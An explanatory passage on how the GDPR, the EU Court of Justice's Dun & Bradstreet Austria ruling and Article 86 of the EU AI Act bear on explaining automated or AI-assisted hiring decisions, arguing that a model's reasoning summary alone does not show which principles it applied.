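Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. For such decisions, Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If a recruiter really made the decision and only consulted the model, these provisions may not apply.

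The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

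Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those that filter job applications. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated. If it significantly and adversely affects someone, they can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

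Neither law mentions reasoning summaries, and the court's case concerned a credit score. A summary may be concise and intelligible but can't on its own establish which principles the model actually applied to the applicant's data. An input-change test would provide the information about different data that the court suggested. Article 86 also covers the system's role in the procedure. To explain that role, the employer would have to describe what its recruiters did with the model's recommendation, which no summary of the model's reasoning contains.
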